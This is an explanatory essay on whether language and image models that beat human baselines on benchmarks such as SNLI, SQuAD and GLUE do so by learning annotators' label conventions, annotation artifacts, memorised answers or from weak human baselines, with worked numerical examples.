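# Do models that outscore humans on benchmarks reproduce the label conventions of their training data?

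## What is a label convention, and what exactly is being claimed?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with stored answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and often with people. In many language and image benchmarks, human annotators choose a label for each item from a short list, and one label per item, the gold label, counts as correct. In the simplest case, a system's score is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label. The human baseline is the score a group of people got on the same benchmark.

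Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that the best systems outscored the human baselines on six of eight popular language benchmarks. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of one branch of the field, warns that above-human skill is often difficult to prove, even when an above-human score seems to suggest it. Part of the difficulty is that a score measures agreement with annotators, and a system can agree with them for reasons other than being right.

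### From a caption to a score

The history of one item shows where such reasons could enter. The item comes from natural language inference, a task in which the reader gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels for how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means it might be true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they collected 570,152 such pairs for the SNLI dataset in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

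The premise was a photo caption, "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella." A crowdworker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the caption without the photo and had to write three new captions: one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The worker wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" as the neutral caption, which gave the pair its first label. Four more workers then labelled the pair. Two chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. SNLI assigns a gold label when at least three of the five labels agree, so this pair's gold label is neutral.

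All five annotators agreed on 58% of the SNLI pairs that went to a vote. Only about 2% failed to get three matching votes, and Bowman and colleagues left those out of their experiments. Kappa, a common measure of inter-annotator agreement, corrects for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected from guessing, divided by one minus the agreement expected from guessing, so perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives 0. SNLI's kappa was 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral.

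Only about a tenth of the pairs went to a vote. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 voted pairs for testing and another 10,000 for development, and the remaining 550,152 became training data. More than nine in ten training pairs have only one label, given by the person who wrote the hypothesis. The data were split by caption, so no caption appears in more than one set, but the same worker's sentences can appear in both training and test data.

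An algorithm adjusts a label-trained model until its outputs match the labels on the training pairs as closely as possible. The model then answers the test pairs. A zero-shot model gets only task instructions, with no labelled examples from the benchmark. According to Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the best test score rose from 78.2% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021. An individual annotator's label matches the gold label, which the annotators decide by vote, 89.0% of the time. That figure is a rough human baseline because it covers all the voted pairs and each annotator's own vote helped decide the gold label. The best model nevertheless appears to predict the gold label better than individual annotators do, by 4.1 points.

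### Convention, error and artifact

A label convention is a regular way in which annotators choose labels that does not follow from the task as an outsider would understand it. Natural language inference practically requires one. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" paired with the same sentence about the Atlantic. If both sentences describe the same event, they contradict each other. If there may have been two boats, the pair is neutral. Defining a contradiction as "definitely false" does not settle which label is right, and both policies have awkward results. If annotators always assume a single event, for example, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today." SNLI's designers reduced the problem by asking workers to describe one pictured scene, which favours the same-event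 reading. Someone who doesn't know this convention and labels the boat pair neutral has made no mistake, but would be marked wrong on a benchmark that assumes one event.

In a starker case, from hate speech, *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) sorts tweets with veiled hateful content into six categories, including "Incitement to Violence". The definition of that category covers posts that flaunt an in-group's unity and power or elevate known hate groups, so a phrase like "white brotherhood" can qualify without calling for an attack. Someone who knew only the category's name would be unlikely to guess this rule. The three research assistants who labelled the tweets first practised on seven pilot batches.

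In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, a study of 24 papers, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested a zero-shot model, Jev, on 900 of these posts, giving it only the category names. Jev put 85 posts under "Incitement to Violence", where the gold labels have 150. Šuppa and Kopčan explain the gap by saying that the missing posts are the ones about supremacy and hate groups. The totals alone cannot show this, but the written definition makes it a good explanation.

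ElSherief and colleagues published this convention and cite scholarship in its support, and it need not be a mistake. It counts as a convention because the rule the annotators followed differs from what an outsider would take the label to mean. Giving the outsider the definition would reduce that difference.

Other conventions may be harder to write down. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three large language models grade material that people had already graded, including learners' essays and chatbot replies. On six of the seven sets, all four AI judges gave lower marks on average than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest unstated rating conventions as a possible cause. If so, the raters shared a sense of what deserves a middling mark, and the rubric did not state it.

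A label error is a gold label that careful, informed reviewers reject. BoolQ, one of the tasks in SuperGLUE (a collection of language tests with published human scores), asks yes/no questions about short passages. One question is "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel", and its passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo". The gold label is TRUE, meaning that it is bad. Declerck and colleagues call this label blatantly wrong, and it is hard to think of a reading of the passage that supports it.

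Repeated errors are harder to classify. In CommitmentBank, another SuperGLUE task, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", the hypothesis is "they should abolish it", and the gold label is FALSE. Declerck and colleagues found the same pattern in item after item, and they object that not thinking something is true does not make it false. Arguably, though, "I don't think so" means no in ordinary conversation. Either way, the labels follow a rule simple enough for a model to learn, and a person who applies strict logic loses points. The shower-gel label follows no visible rule. A model could match it by luck, by misreading the passage in the same way, or by having seen the answer before, but probably not by learning from other items.

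The third source of trouble is the annotation artifact, a feature of an item that predicts the gold label because of how somebody wrote the item. It does not change the labels. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which found that negation words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction in SNLI. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the definitely false sentence. Adding "not" is a quick way to write such a sentence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that "nobody is" always came with the contradiction label in the data examined.

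Some artifacts may come from the instructions, which gave workers "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence for a caption about two dogs in a field. Both "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. An artifact skews the collection, but Gururangan and colleagues stress that it makes no particular example incorrect. A model trained on half a million pairs can ignore the premise and answer "contradiction" when "nobody" appears, while a person who takes the test without training has had no chance to learn that pattern.

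Voting does not remove all of this, and a small piece of measurement theory explains why. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as an imperfect reading of a true value. When annotator *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, the result is

*Y<sub>ijt</sub>* = *μ<sub>j</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* + *ρ<sub>i</sub>* + *σ<sub>ijt</sub>*

Here *μ* is the true label and the other terms are errors. (The plus signs are schematic, since the labels are categories rather than numbers.) The term *β* is error caused by the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk, so even attentive annotators may mislabel it. The term *ρ* is error caused by the person, such as an annotator without medical knowledge who rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. The term *σ* is a passing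 slip, as when a tired annotator who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is marks the claim false. A vote among five people tends to cancel *σ*, and *ρ* as well if the five have different leanings, but it cannot cancel what all five share. A convention that every annotator has absorbed therefore ends up in the gold labels of both training and test items.

### The claim and its rivals

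The margin is the model's score minus the human baseline. The strong form of the claim is that convention accounts for the whole margin, so the model would score no higher than people without what it has learned about the annotators. The weak form is that convention accounts for part of the margin. Both forms count artifacts and repeated errors as conventions, because a model can also learn these from a benchmark's labels and an untrained person cannot be expected to know them.

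Both forms are compatible with the model having skill. In the SNLI case 4.1 points are in dispute, and a defender of the strong form can accept that the model earned most of the other 89 by understanding English. A tenth of a point would be enough to make the weak form true. The interesting quantity is the size of the share, which may well differ between benchmarks and between label-trained and zero-shot models. Declerck and colleagues saw no real evidence that the language models of 2023 were superhuman, but added that nobody could claim the opposite without experiments under the right conditions.

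A model might score above humans because it has learned the label conventions, has real skill at the task, has memorised test items, or is being compared with a poor human baseline. Several of these can contribute to the score on one benchmark, but they lead to different predictions.

If the model outscores humans only because it is better at the task, its lead should remain after rescoring, which means correcting the gold labels and scoring the same answers again. It should also answer the shower-gel question correctly and lose a point for it under the original key.

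If a model's lead over humans comes from learned conventions, it should shrink when the model is tested on work by annotators it didn't learn from. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that accuracy on the question-answering dataset OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from annotators whose work was missing from the training data. Those annotators wrote the questions, so the drop reflects writing habits at least as much as labelling habits, and some annotators may just write harder questions. Success on a partial-input test, which shows the model too little of an item to do the task as intended, would be evidence that it uses artifacts. If the labelling errors follow a pattern, another sign is high wrong-key agreement, the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the same wrong label.

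If the wrong labels are one-off slips, high wrong-key agreement suggests memorization instead. A model is contaminated when its training data contains test items or their answers, and the sign of this is that it scores higher on those items than on new ones of the same kind. Declerck and colleagues cite an experiment in which BART, a language model, answered questions from the WebQuestions dataset without looking anything up. It matched the expected answer 76% of the time, but less than 2% of the time when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training.

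A poor human baseline differs from the other explanations because it has nothing to do with the model. The people may have been hurried, badly paid or confused about the task, in which case the model's lead should disappear once attentive people answer the same items. This explanation can be hard to separate from learned conventions. If people catch up after reading the annotators' guidelines, the baseline was poor, but the model had also been benefiting from a convention. It would help to compare two new groups, both with more time and better pay but only one with the guidelines. Any advantage for the group with the guidelines would measure how much knowing the convention raises scores.

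## How can a model trained on human labels score higher than humans?

A model that learns only to match annotators' labels can still score higher than those annotators. This can happen in two quite different ways.

The model can average away random slips. Suppose that each annotator gets 80% of yes/no items right and slips at random on the rest. A majority vote among five such annotators is right 94.2% of the time, because it fails only when at least three of them slip on the same item. A model trained on many thousands of labels gets a similar benefit without a vote. Random slips don't depend on an item's content, so the rule that best fits the labels leaves them out. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) traces this idea to psychology, where work from 1970 found that a model fitted to experts' predictions could predict better than the experts did.

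The model can also learn label conventions that the annotators share. These conventions are related to the content of the items, so learning them helps the model match the labels. Learning a convention does not bring the model closer to the truth, and it moves the model further away if the convention is mistaken.

### A test of 1,000 items

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items, and 900 of the gold labels are correct. Another 60 are wrong because the annotators followed a mistaken convention that a model can learn, and the remaining 40 are wrong because of random slips. These numbers are invented, and real benchmarks differ in how many labels are wrong and why.

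An outside reader who doesn't know the convention answers 96% of all items correctly and so matches 864 of the 900 correct gold labels. The other 100 gold labels are wrong, and the reader matches four of them by making a mistake, for a total of 868 matches, or 86.8%. A model is as skilled as the reader but gives the conventional answer on all 60 convention items.

| Matches with the gold label | Items | Reader | Model that follows the convention | Perfect reader |
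|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label right | 900 | 864 | 864 | 900 |
| Gold label wrong by convention | 60 | 2.4 | 60 | 0 |
| Gold label wrong by a slip | 40 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| **Score against the gold labels** | | 86.8% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| **Accuracy against the truth** | | 96.0% | 90.2% | 100% |

The model scores 5.8 points higher than the reader on the benchmark, but 5.8 points lower when answers are checked against the truth. The gaps are equal because, on a yes/no item, giving the conventional answer instead of the right one adds one match with the gold labels and removes one correct answer. Even a reader with perfect skill would score only 3.2 points higher on the benchmark, which is not enough to catch up with the model.

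The general case needs a few symbols. Let *g* be the share of gold labels that are right, *c* the share that are wrong by convention and *s* the share that are wrong by slips, so that *g* + *c* + *s* = 1. Let *a* be the test-taker's accuracy outside the convention items, and *f* the share of the convention items on which the test-taker gives the conventional answer. Then

score = *ag* + *fc* + (1 − *a*)*s*

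accuracy = *ag* + (1 − *f*)*c* + *as*

For someone who doesn't know the convention, *f* is 1 − *a*, the ordinary rate of mistakes, and the score reduces to *ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*). As long as most gold labels are right, the score rises with *a*, up to a maximum of *g* when *a* is 1. If *g* is 90%, raising *a* by one point raises the score by only 0.8 points.

A score above *g* therefore needs an explanation other than skill. The model in the example matches about 926 gold labels and only 900 are right, so it must match at least 26 wrong ones. One might reply that the mislabelled items are probably the hard ones, and that the model and the annotators simply stumbled in the same places. That isn't enough if they stumbled independently. Say that the gold label of item *j* is right with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*, and that the model answers the item correctly with probability *a<sub>j</sub>*.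 The chance of a match is

*a<sub>j</sub>q<sub>j</sub>* + (1 − *a<sub>j</sub>*)(1 − *q<sub>j</sub>*)

and this is never more than *q<sub>j</sub>* as long as *q<sub>j</sub>* is at least one half. Averaging over the whole test gives an expected score of at most *g*, however the difficulty is spread.

A model can beat *g* by more than luck only if one of the two conditions fails. On some items, the annotators may tend to choose the wrong answer, and the model may tend to choose it too. This is a convention in the broad sense, which includes misreadings that most people share. Otherwise, the model's answer must depend on the particular label the annotators happened to give, which means the model has memorised it. Luck matters only for scores close to *g*, since the outside reader's score would typically vary by about 0.6 points between tests of this size.

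A score above *g* is evidence that a model follows the convention, but a lower score doesn't rule that out. A model that follows the convention everywhere and gets 89.3% of the other items right ties with the outside reader at 86.8%, although its true accuracy is 83.9%. The inference also requires an accurate estimate of *g*. Reviewers who share the convention would accept the 60 bad labels as correct, estimate *g* at 96% and see nothing odd in a score of 92.6%.

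### Why agreement between annotators is not a ceiling

A model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with one another. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 20% of yes/no items, independently. They are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%, because only that annotator's errors lower the agreement. Researchers nevertheless often propose inter-annotator agreement as the limit on model performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in university lectures, textbook authors' slides and papers from prominent journals.

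Richie and colleagues confirmed this with simulations. In the simplest one, each item has a single number, and two annotators are more likely to say yes as that number rises, with the probability increasing smoothly. Each annotator labels half of 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, learns from the combined labels. The annotators and the model then label 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the model averaged an F1 score of 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators averaged 0.58 against each other. (F1 balances the share of yes answers that are right against the share of yes items found.) Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. Both simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling the test items twice. The model would then agree with that person's labels more than the person's two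 sets of labels agree with each other.

Harder versions gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made their choices more consistent and hid from the model one of the two things the annotators were looking at. Richie and colleagues ran all 27 combinations with two models. The one that always chose its likelier answer fell short of inter-annotator agreement in one combination, and the one whose answers were noisy fell short in seven. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems, across six papers, that had outscored inter-annotator agreement.

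The averaging explanation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently of one another. It fits the results for different thresholds less well. The further apart the two thresholds were, the more the model's score exceeded inter-annotator agreement, because the model learned a compromise between them. A threshold is a habit rather than a mistake, and nothing in the simulation makes the compromise correct, so the model's lead came partly from learning the annotators' average habit. A model can therefore beat inter-annotator agreement by averaging out mistakes or by learning habits, and neither is a great achievement. The best model's lead over individual annotators on SNLI doesn't mean it exceeded an upper limit on model performance.

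Xu and colleagues tried to use agreement between annotators to prove that a model is better than they are, even when nobody knows the true answers. They use two bounds. The average annotator's true accuracy is at most roughly the square root of the average agreement between pairs of annotators. For the pair above, this upper bound is √0.68, or 82.5%, slightly more than their real accuracy of 80%. The model's true accuracy is at least its score against the gold labels. If that score exceeds the annotators' upper bound by more than sampling error, the model is better than the average annotator. Xu and colleagues concluded that, under their assumptions, several models for sentiment analysis and natural language inference were very probably superhuman.

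The bound on the annotators holds even if their errors aren't independent, as long as one annotator's being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. Shared mistakes raise agreement, which raises the bound in the annotators' favour. The bound on the model is more fragile because it assumes that, where the gold label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the error. Whether label-trained models do this is the question in dispute. In the 1,000-item test, the model that follows the convention gives the right answer on about 38 of the 100 mislabelled items and repeats the error on about 62. The method would therefore put its true accuracy at 92.6% or higher, when it is actually 90.2%.

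### Models that outdo their teachers

Averaging works in practice, and chess is a clear example because the rules determine who wins. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate games from the website Lichess, using only players whose ratings stayed below a cap. The training data included moves and results, but not ratings or the rules of chess. The models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

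The models outplayed the players in their training data only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how a model picks among probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as those players would, so it performs like their average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this average can't beat the best player in the group. Near zero, the model always plays the most probable move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. If 40% of them find the good move and the rest scatter over a dozen bad ones, the model plays the good move every time. A classifier that outputs its most probable label gets the same advantage automatically.

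The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data lacked diversity, and they found less variety in the moves once they included players with higher ratings. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. The better players presumably share weaknesses, which voting cannot remove. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their models remove errors and give no evidence of new ideas.

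In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of independent errors. They invented a set of facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This is possible because the false beliefs are spread over many wrong answers, so the 20 or so experts who give the right answer outnumber those who give any particular wrong one. On a yes/no question, the 80 or so who are wrong would all give the same answer and outvote the rest.

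Abreu and colleagues doubt that people's errors are independent in practice, since non-experts often share misconceptions. They describe two other ways a model can outperform the people it learned from, neither of which requires independent errors. If people write mostly about what they know, a model can learn each topic from those who understand it. A model can also combine facts when no single person knew all of them. Neither helps much if annotators label whatever items they are given and all share the same habit.

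In the experiment closest to the 1,000-item example, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

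The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they sometimes agreed on wrong answers. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warn against assuming that the problem will shrink as models improve. A small model's errors may be hard for a large model to imitate, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, including human errors.

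Burns and colleagues tested which errors students copy by holding the accuracy of the labels fixed and changing only the kind of error. They used science questions and simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. In one condition, the wrong labels came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly, and the student barely improved on the supervisor. In another condition, the wrong labels were random flips, and the student's accuracy rose far above that of the labels. When the researchers added random flips to the reproducible errors, the student performed about as well as the supervisor had before the flips, which suggests that it corrected the random errors but still copied the supervisor's.

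Other variants of the experiment gave similar results. When the researchers reversed the labels of the longest questions, an arbitrary rule that is easy to learn, students fitted these errors much faster than a weak model's errors. When each prompt stated the supervisor's label, the share of the gap that students recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Theoretical work also suggests that the teacher's weaknesses limit the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend on how good the weak model is, and advises against training too long on the weak model's labels.

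Because these experiments use artificial errors, they don't show how many human mistakes are slips and how many are habits. Chew and colleagues point out that methods for handling bad labels often assume random flips, or flips that depend only on the true class, because real labelling errors are poorly understood. The split matters because, at the same average error rate, a student can end up far ahead of its teacher or almost level with it.

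### Scores too good for the labels

Averaging has a limit too. If annotators would split 80 to 20 on an item, the best a model can do is predict the majority label, and it will disagree with a randomly chosen annotator 20% of the time. The average of these minority shares over all items is the irreducible error, also called the Bayes error. For yes/no items, where a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of annotators would say yes to item *i*, it is

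(1/*n*) Σ min(*p<sub>i</sub>*, 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

This limit applies to predicting labels, not to finding the truth. If every annotator follows the same convention on an item, the minority share is zero and the item adds nothing to the irreducible error. In the 1,000-item test, a model with perfect skill that also knew the convention would miss only the 40 slips and score 96.0%. Skill alone can't explain a score above 90.0%, and skill combined with knowledge of the convention can't explain one above 96.0%, which leaves memorised answers or luck.

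*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the formula above as an estimator. It requires only the annotators' votes, not a model or the items themselves. Using the votes in place of the true probabilities assumes that each vote is an independent draw from the labels annotators might give that item.

Ishida and colleagues estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used CIFAR-10H, a companion dataset with about 50 human labels for each test image, and grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways, such as animals against artifacts. In all four, an image classifier called the Vision Transformer made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible.

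The researchers first suspected that the classifier had overfit to the test set, which contains duplicates of training images. Replacing the duplicates raised the classifier's error slightly, and a newly collected test set raised it much more, but even then the error stayed below the estimated minimum. A better explanation is that the two sets of labels were made differently. The original labels came from the search terms used to find the pictures, and annotators then removed mistakes. The second set came from 50 annotators per image, who disagreed more because they had to choose a class from a blurry thumbnail. When the classifier was scored against labels drawn from those annotators, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

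In this case, the model may really have classified small images better than the people who set the human ceiling, because it learned from labels that contained more information than the thumbnails those people saw. Neither averaging nor convention explains this. A score above the ceiling can mean that one group of annotators supplied the gold labels and another, working under worse conditions, set the ceiling.

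Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a correction in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They use the second group's votes to rank the images from least to most likely to be an animal, then refit the probabilities to the original labels while keeping that order. This requires only the ranking to be right, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 estimate to a far more plausible level. The corrected estimate also inherits any conventions in the original labels. Ushio and colleagues suggest that a score beyond the limit may be a sign that the model trained on the test set, but checking for this requires a very precise estimate. They show that having only 50 votes per image could make the estimated minimum error up to 0.28 percentage points too low, while the Vision Transformer's total error was 0.05%.

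Accuracy is a poor measure when a class is rare or labels are noisy, so *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) extends the approach to two other measures. One is the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. The other is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one.

Most benchmarks have far fewer than 50 votes per item, so the estimated limit can vary widely. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied GoEmotions, a dataset in which an average of 3.41 annotators labelled each text, choosing from 27 emotions and neutral. Estimates of the irreducible share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had already passed the limit.

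Inoshita's method splits the annotators in two, estimates the limit from one half and scores the classifier against the other, so that the same mistakes can't affect both. If the classifier still beats the limit, a fixed rule treats this as a warning of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched scoring, not as superhuman performance. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) had similarly warned that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may be learning noise in the dataset. Inoshita also defines the limit relative to a particular group of annotators, their guidelines and their labels, so a different group could have a different limit. For GoEmotions, the only claim that passed all the checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was irreducible.

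## How were the human scores obtained?

A low human score can make a model look better than people, regardless of what the model has learned. Declerck and colleagues complain that language researchers often estimate human performance naively or vaguely. One of the most famous human scores was originally little more than a check on a dataset's quality.

### One annotator's answer against the others'

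That score comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test built from Wikipedia. A crowdworker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the words that answered each one. For the development and test questions, at least two more workers then saw the paragraph and the questions, and selected the shortest stretch of text that answered each question. Their recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. At $9 an hour, that comes to six cents an answer.

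Each test question therefore had at least three answers. To get a human score, the researchers treated the second answer as a test-taker's and scored it in two ways, using the others as gold labels. Exact match gives full credit if the answer is identical to any gold label, ignoring punctuation and articles, and none otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

Suppose the second worker selected "monsoon trough" and the gold label is "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match is 0. For F1, both of the worker's words appear in the gold label, so precision is 1, but they cover only two of its four words once "the" is dropped, so recall is 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

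2 × 1 × ½ / (1 + ½) = 0.67

The worker understood the paragraph but lost a third of the credit on F1 and all of it on exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues describe this pair of answers as typical and report that most mismatches came from differences in inessential words rather than real disagreement. On the development set, human F1 was 95.4% when the answer was a person's name, which has obvious boundaries, and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase.

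The scoring favors models, because a model earns credit for matching any of the three answers, while the person can only match one of the other two. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, to which one worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". If the worker who answered "Edinburgh" represents human performance, the human score on that question is zero, but a model that gives the same answer gets full marks because the worker's answer is one of its gold labels.

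An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every question has two acceptable boundaries, and each worker independently picks the more popular one 70% of the time. A worker then matches at least one of two others on 79% of questions. A model that always picks the popular boundary matches at least one of three workers on 97.3%, so it leads by 18.3 points without understanding the questions any better. About 12 of those points come from learning which boundary annotators usually choose, which is a label convention, and the other 6 from having a third answer to match.

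*FQuAD* (2020), which introduced a French counterpart, used a slightly fairer method. It treated each of the three answers in turn as the human answer and averaged the results. The score therefore doesn't depend on which worker's answer comes second, but people still lose credit for choosing different answer boundaries. On the first version of the French test, humans scored 92.1% on F1 and only 78.4% on exact match.

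### "Better than humans at reading"

On SQuAD 1.1, the version that became the standard test, the human score was 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (2018). In January 2018 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44% on exact match. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* announced the result as a first for machines and mentioned that the human score it beat was for exact match. Fortune made a broader claim in its headline, *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and reported Microsoft's score as 82.650%, against a human score of 82.304%.

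The test has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead was about 13 questions and Microsoft's about 33. The human score had been more than five points lower, at 77.0%, on the first version of the dataset. Differences in answer boundaries alone could easily account for a lead of 13 questions, and the F1 scores suggest they did. On F1, a more forgiving measure, models did not pass the human score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

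Full Fact quotes Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to assess the dataset, not people's abilities. Similar headlines appeared in 2024 about a whole range of benchmarks. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* objects that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from being better than them at it. It gives four reasons why a model's score can mislead, including contamination and shortcuts, but doesn't consider whether the human scores were too low.

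### What practised readers score

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They suspected that the crowdworkers were a weak baseline, since nobody had shown them how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes or given them feedback. The graduate students and postdocs on the team therefore took the test themselves. Each first practiced on 500 training-set questions and compared their answers with the gold labels. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the original development set, using the same interface as the crowdworkers.

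They averaged an F1 score of 95.1%, the same as XLNet, the best of the more than 100 models in the study. XLNet had led the crowdworkers by 3.9 points. On a new set of Wikipedia questions, people and XLNet again scored about the same, at 92.4% and 92.3%. In this case, a better human baseline removed nearly all of the models' lead, though models have since moved a little further ahead.

The experiment doesn't show why the baseline rose. The new test-takers were probably more motivated and more skilled than workers earning six cents an answer, and they had also studied 500 examples of how SQuAD's annotators mark answers. We can't separate the two effects without a second group that skipped those examples.

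Miller and colleagues also collected questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, using the same instructions and the same kind of crowdworker. On the Amazon reviews, human F1 was 3.0 points lower than on the original test, while model F1 was 17.4 points lower on average. People scored 92.1% on these reviews, and the second-best model scored 85.7%. Because the annotation procedure stayed the same, the habits people had learned from 500 Wikipedia examples should have carried over, as should the many more habits the models had learned. People therefore seem to be better than the models at reading unfamiliar kinds of text, an advantage that the tied scores on Wikipedia did not show.

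### Twenty examples against 364,000

Crowdworkers got much less practice in the human baseline for GLUE, the collection of nine language tasks that preceded SuperGLUE (Nangia and Bowman, 2019, *Human vs. Muppet*). For each task, they read brief instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, with a button that revealed the gold labels. Anyone who got at least 65% right could continue. The bar was deliberately low, partly because workers could change their answers after pressing the button. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items (145 for the smallest task), and the majority label counted as the human answer.

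People averaged 87.1, ahead of the label-trained model BERT at 80.5 and the best system of the time, BigBird, at 83.9. Both models still outscored people on three tasks: QQP (judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing), MRPC (whether one sentence paraphrases another), and QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question).

The largest gap was on QQP, where BERT had 364,000 training examples. Nangia and Bowman found that they couldn't write concise instructions that matched the QQP labels. According to the gold labels, asking how you know if you're in love is the same as asking how you know if you're in love "or just attracted to someone", and asking about affordable resorts in Goa is the same as asking about affordable and safe beach resorts there. But asking which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education is labeled as different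 from asking which countries offer Indian students free education. If a rule separates these pairs, nobody could be expected to find it from 20 examples.

People who practise on a few items may not get enough examples to learn even a simple convention. In the 1,000-item test described earlier, a mistaken convention determines 6% of the labels. Someone who practises on 20 such items will see about one case of it, and has a 29% chance of seeing none. With 30 practice items, the chance of seeing none is still 16%. A person who sees a single odd label will probably take it for a slip. At the same rate, a model's training set of 364,000 items would contain nearly 22,000 cases. The same questions then test both the person and the model on the task as described, but they also test the model on a convention it was trained on.

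Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on fewer examples to try to match the workers' conditions more closely. The table shows accuracy on the three tasks where BERT had outscored people.

| Task | People | BERT, all training examples | BERT, 5,000 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 80.4% | 89.3% (364,000) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| MRPC | 80.8% | 85.4% (3,700) | – | 78.5% | 74.0% |
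| QNLI | 91.2% | 92.7% (108,000) | 89.2% | 86.6% | 85.7% |

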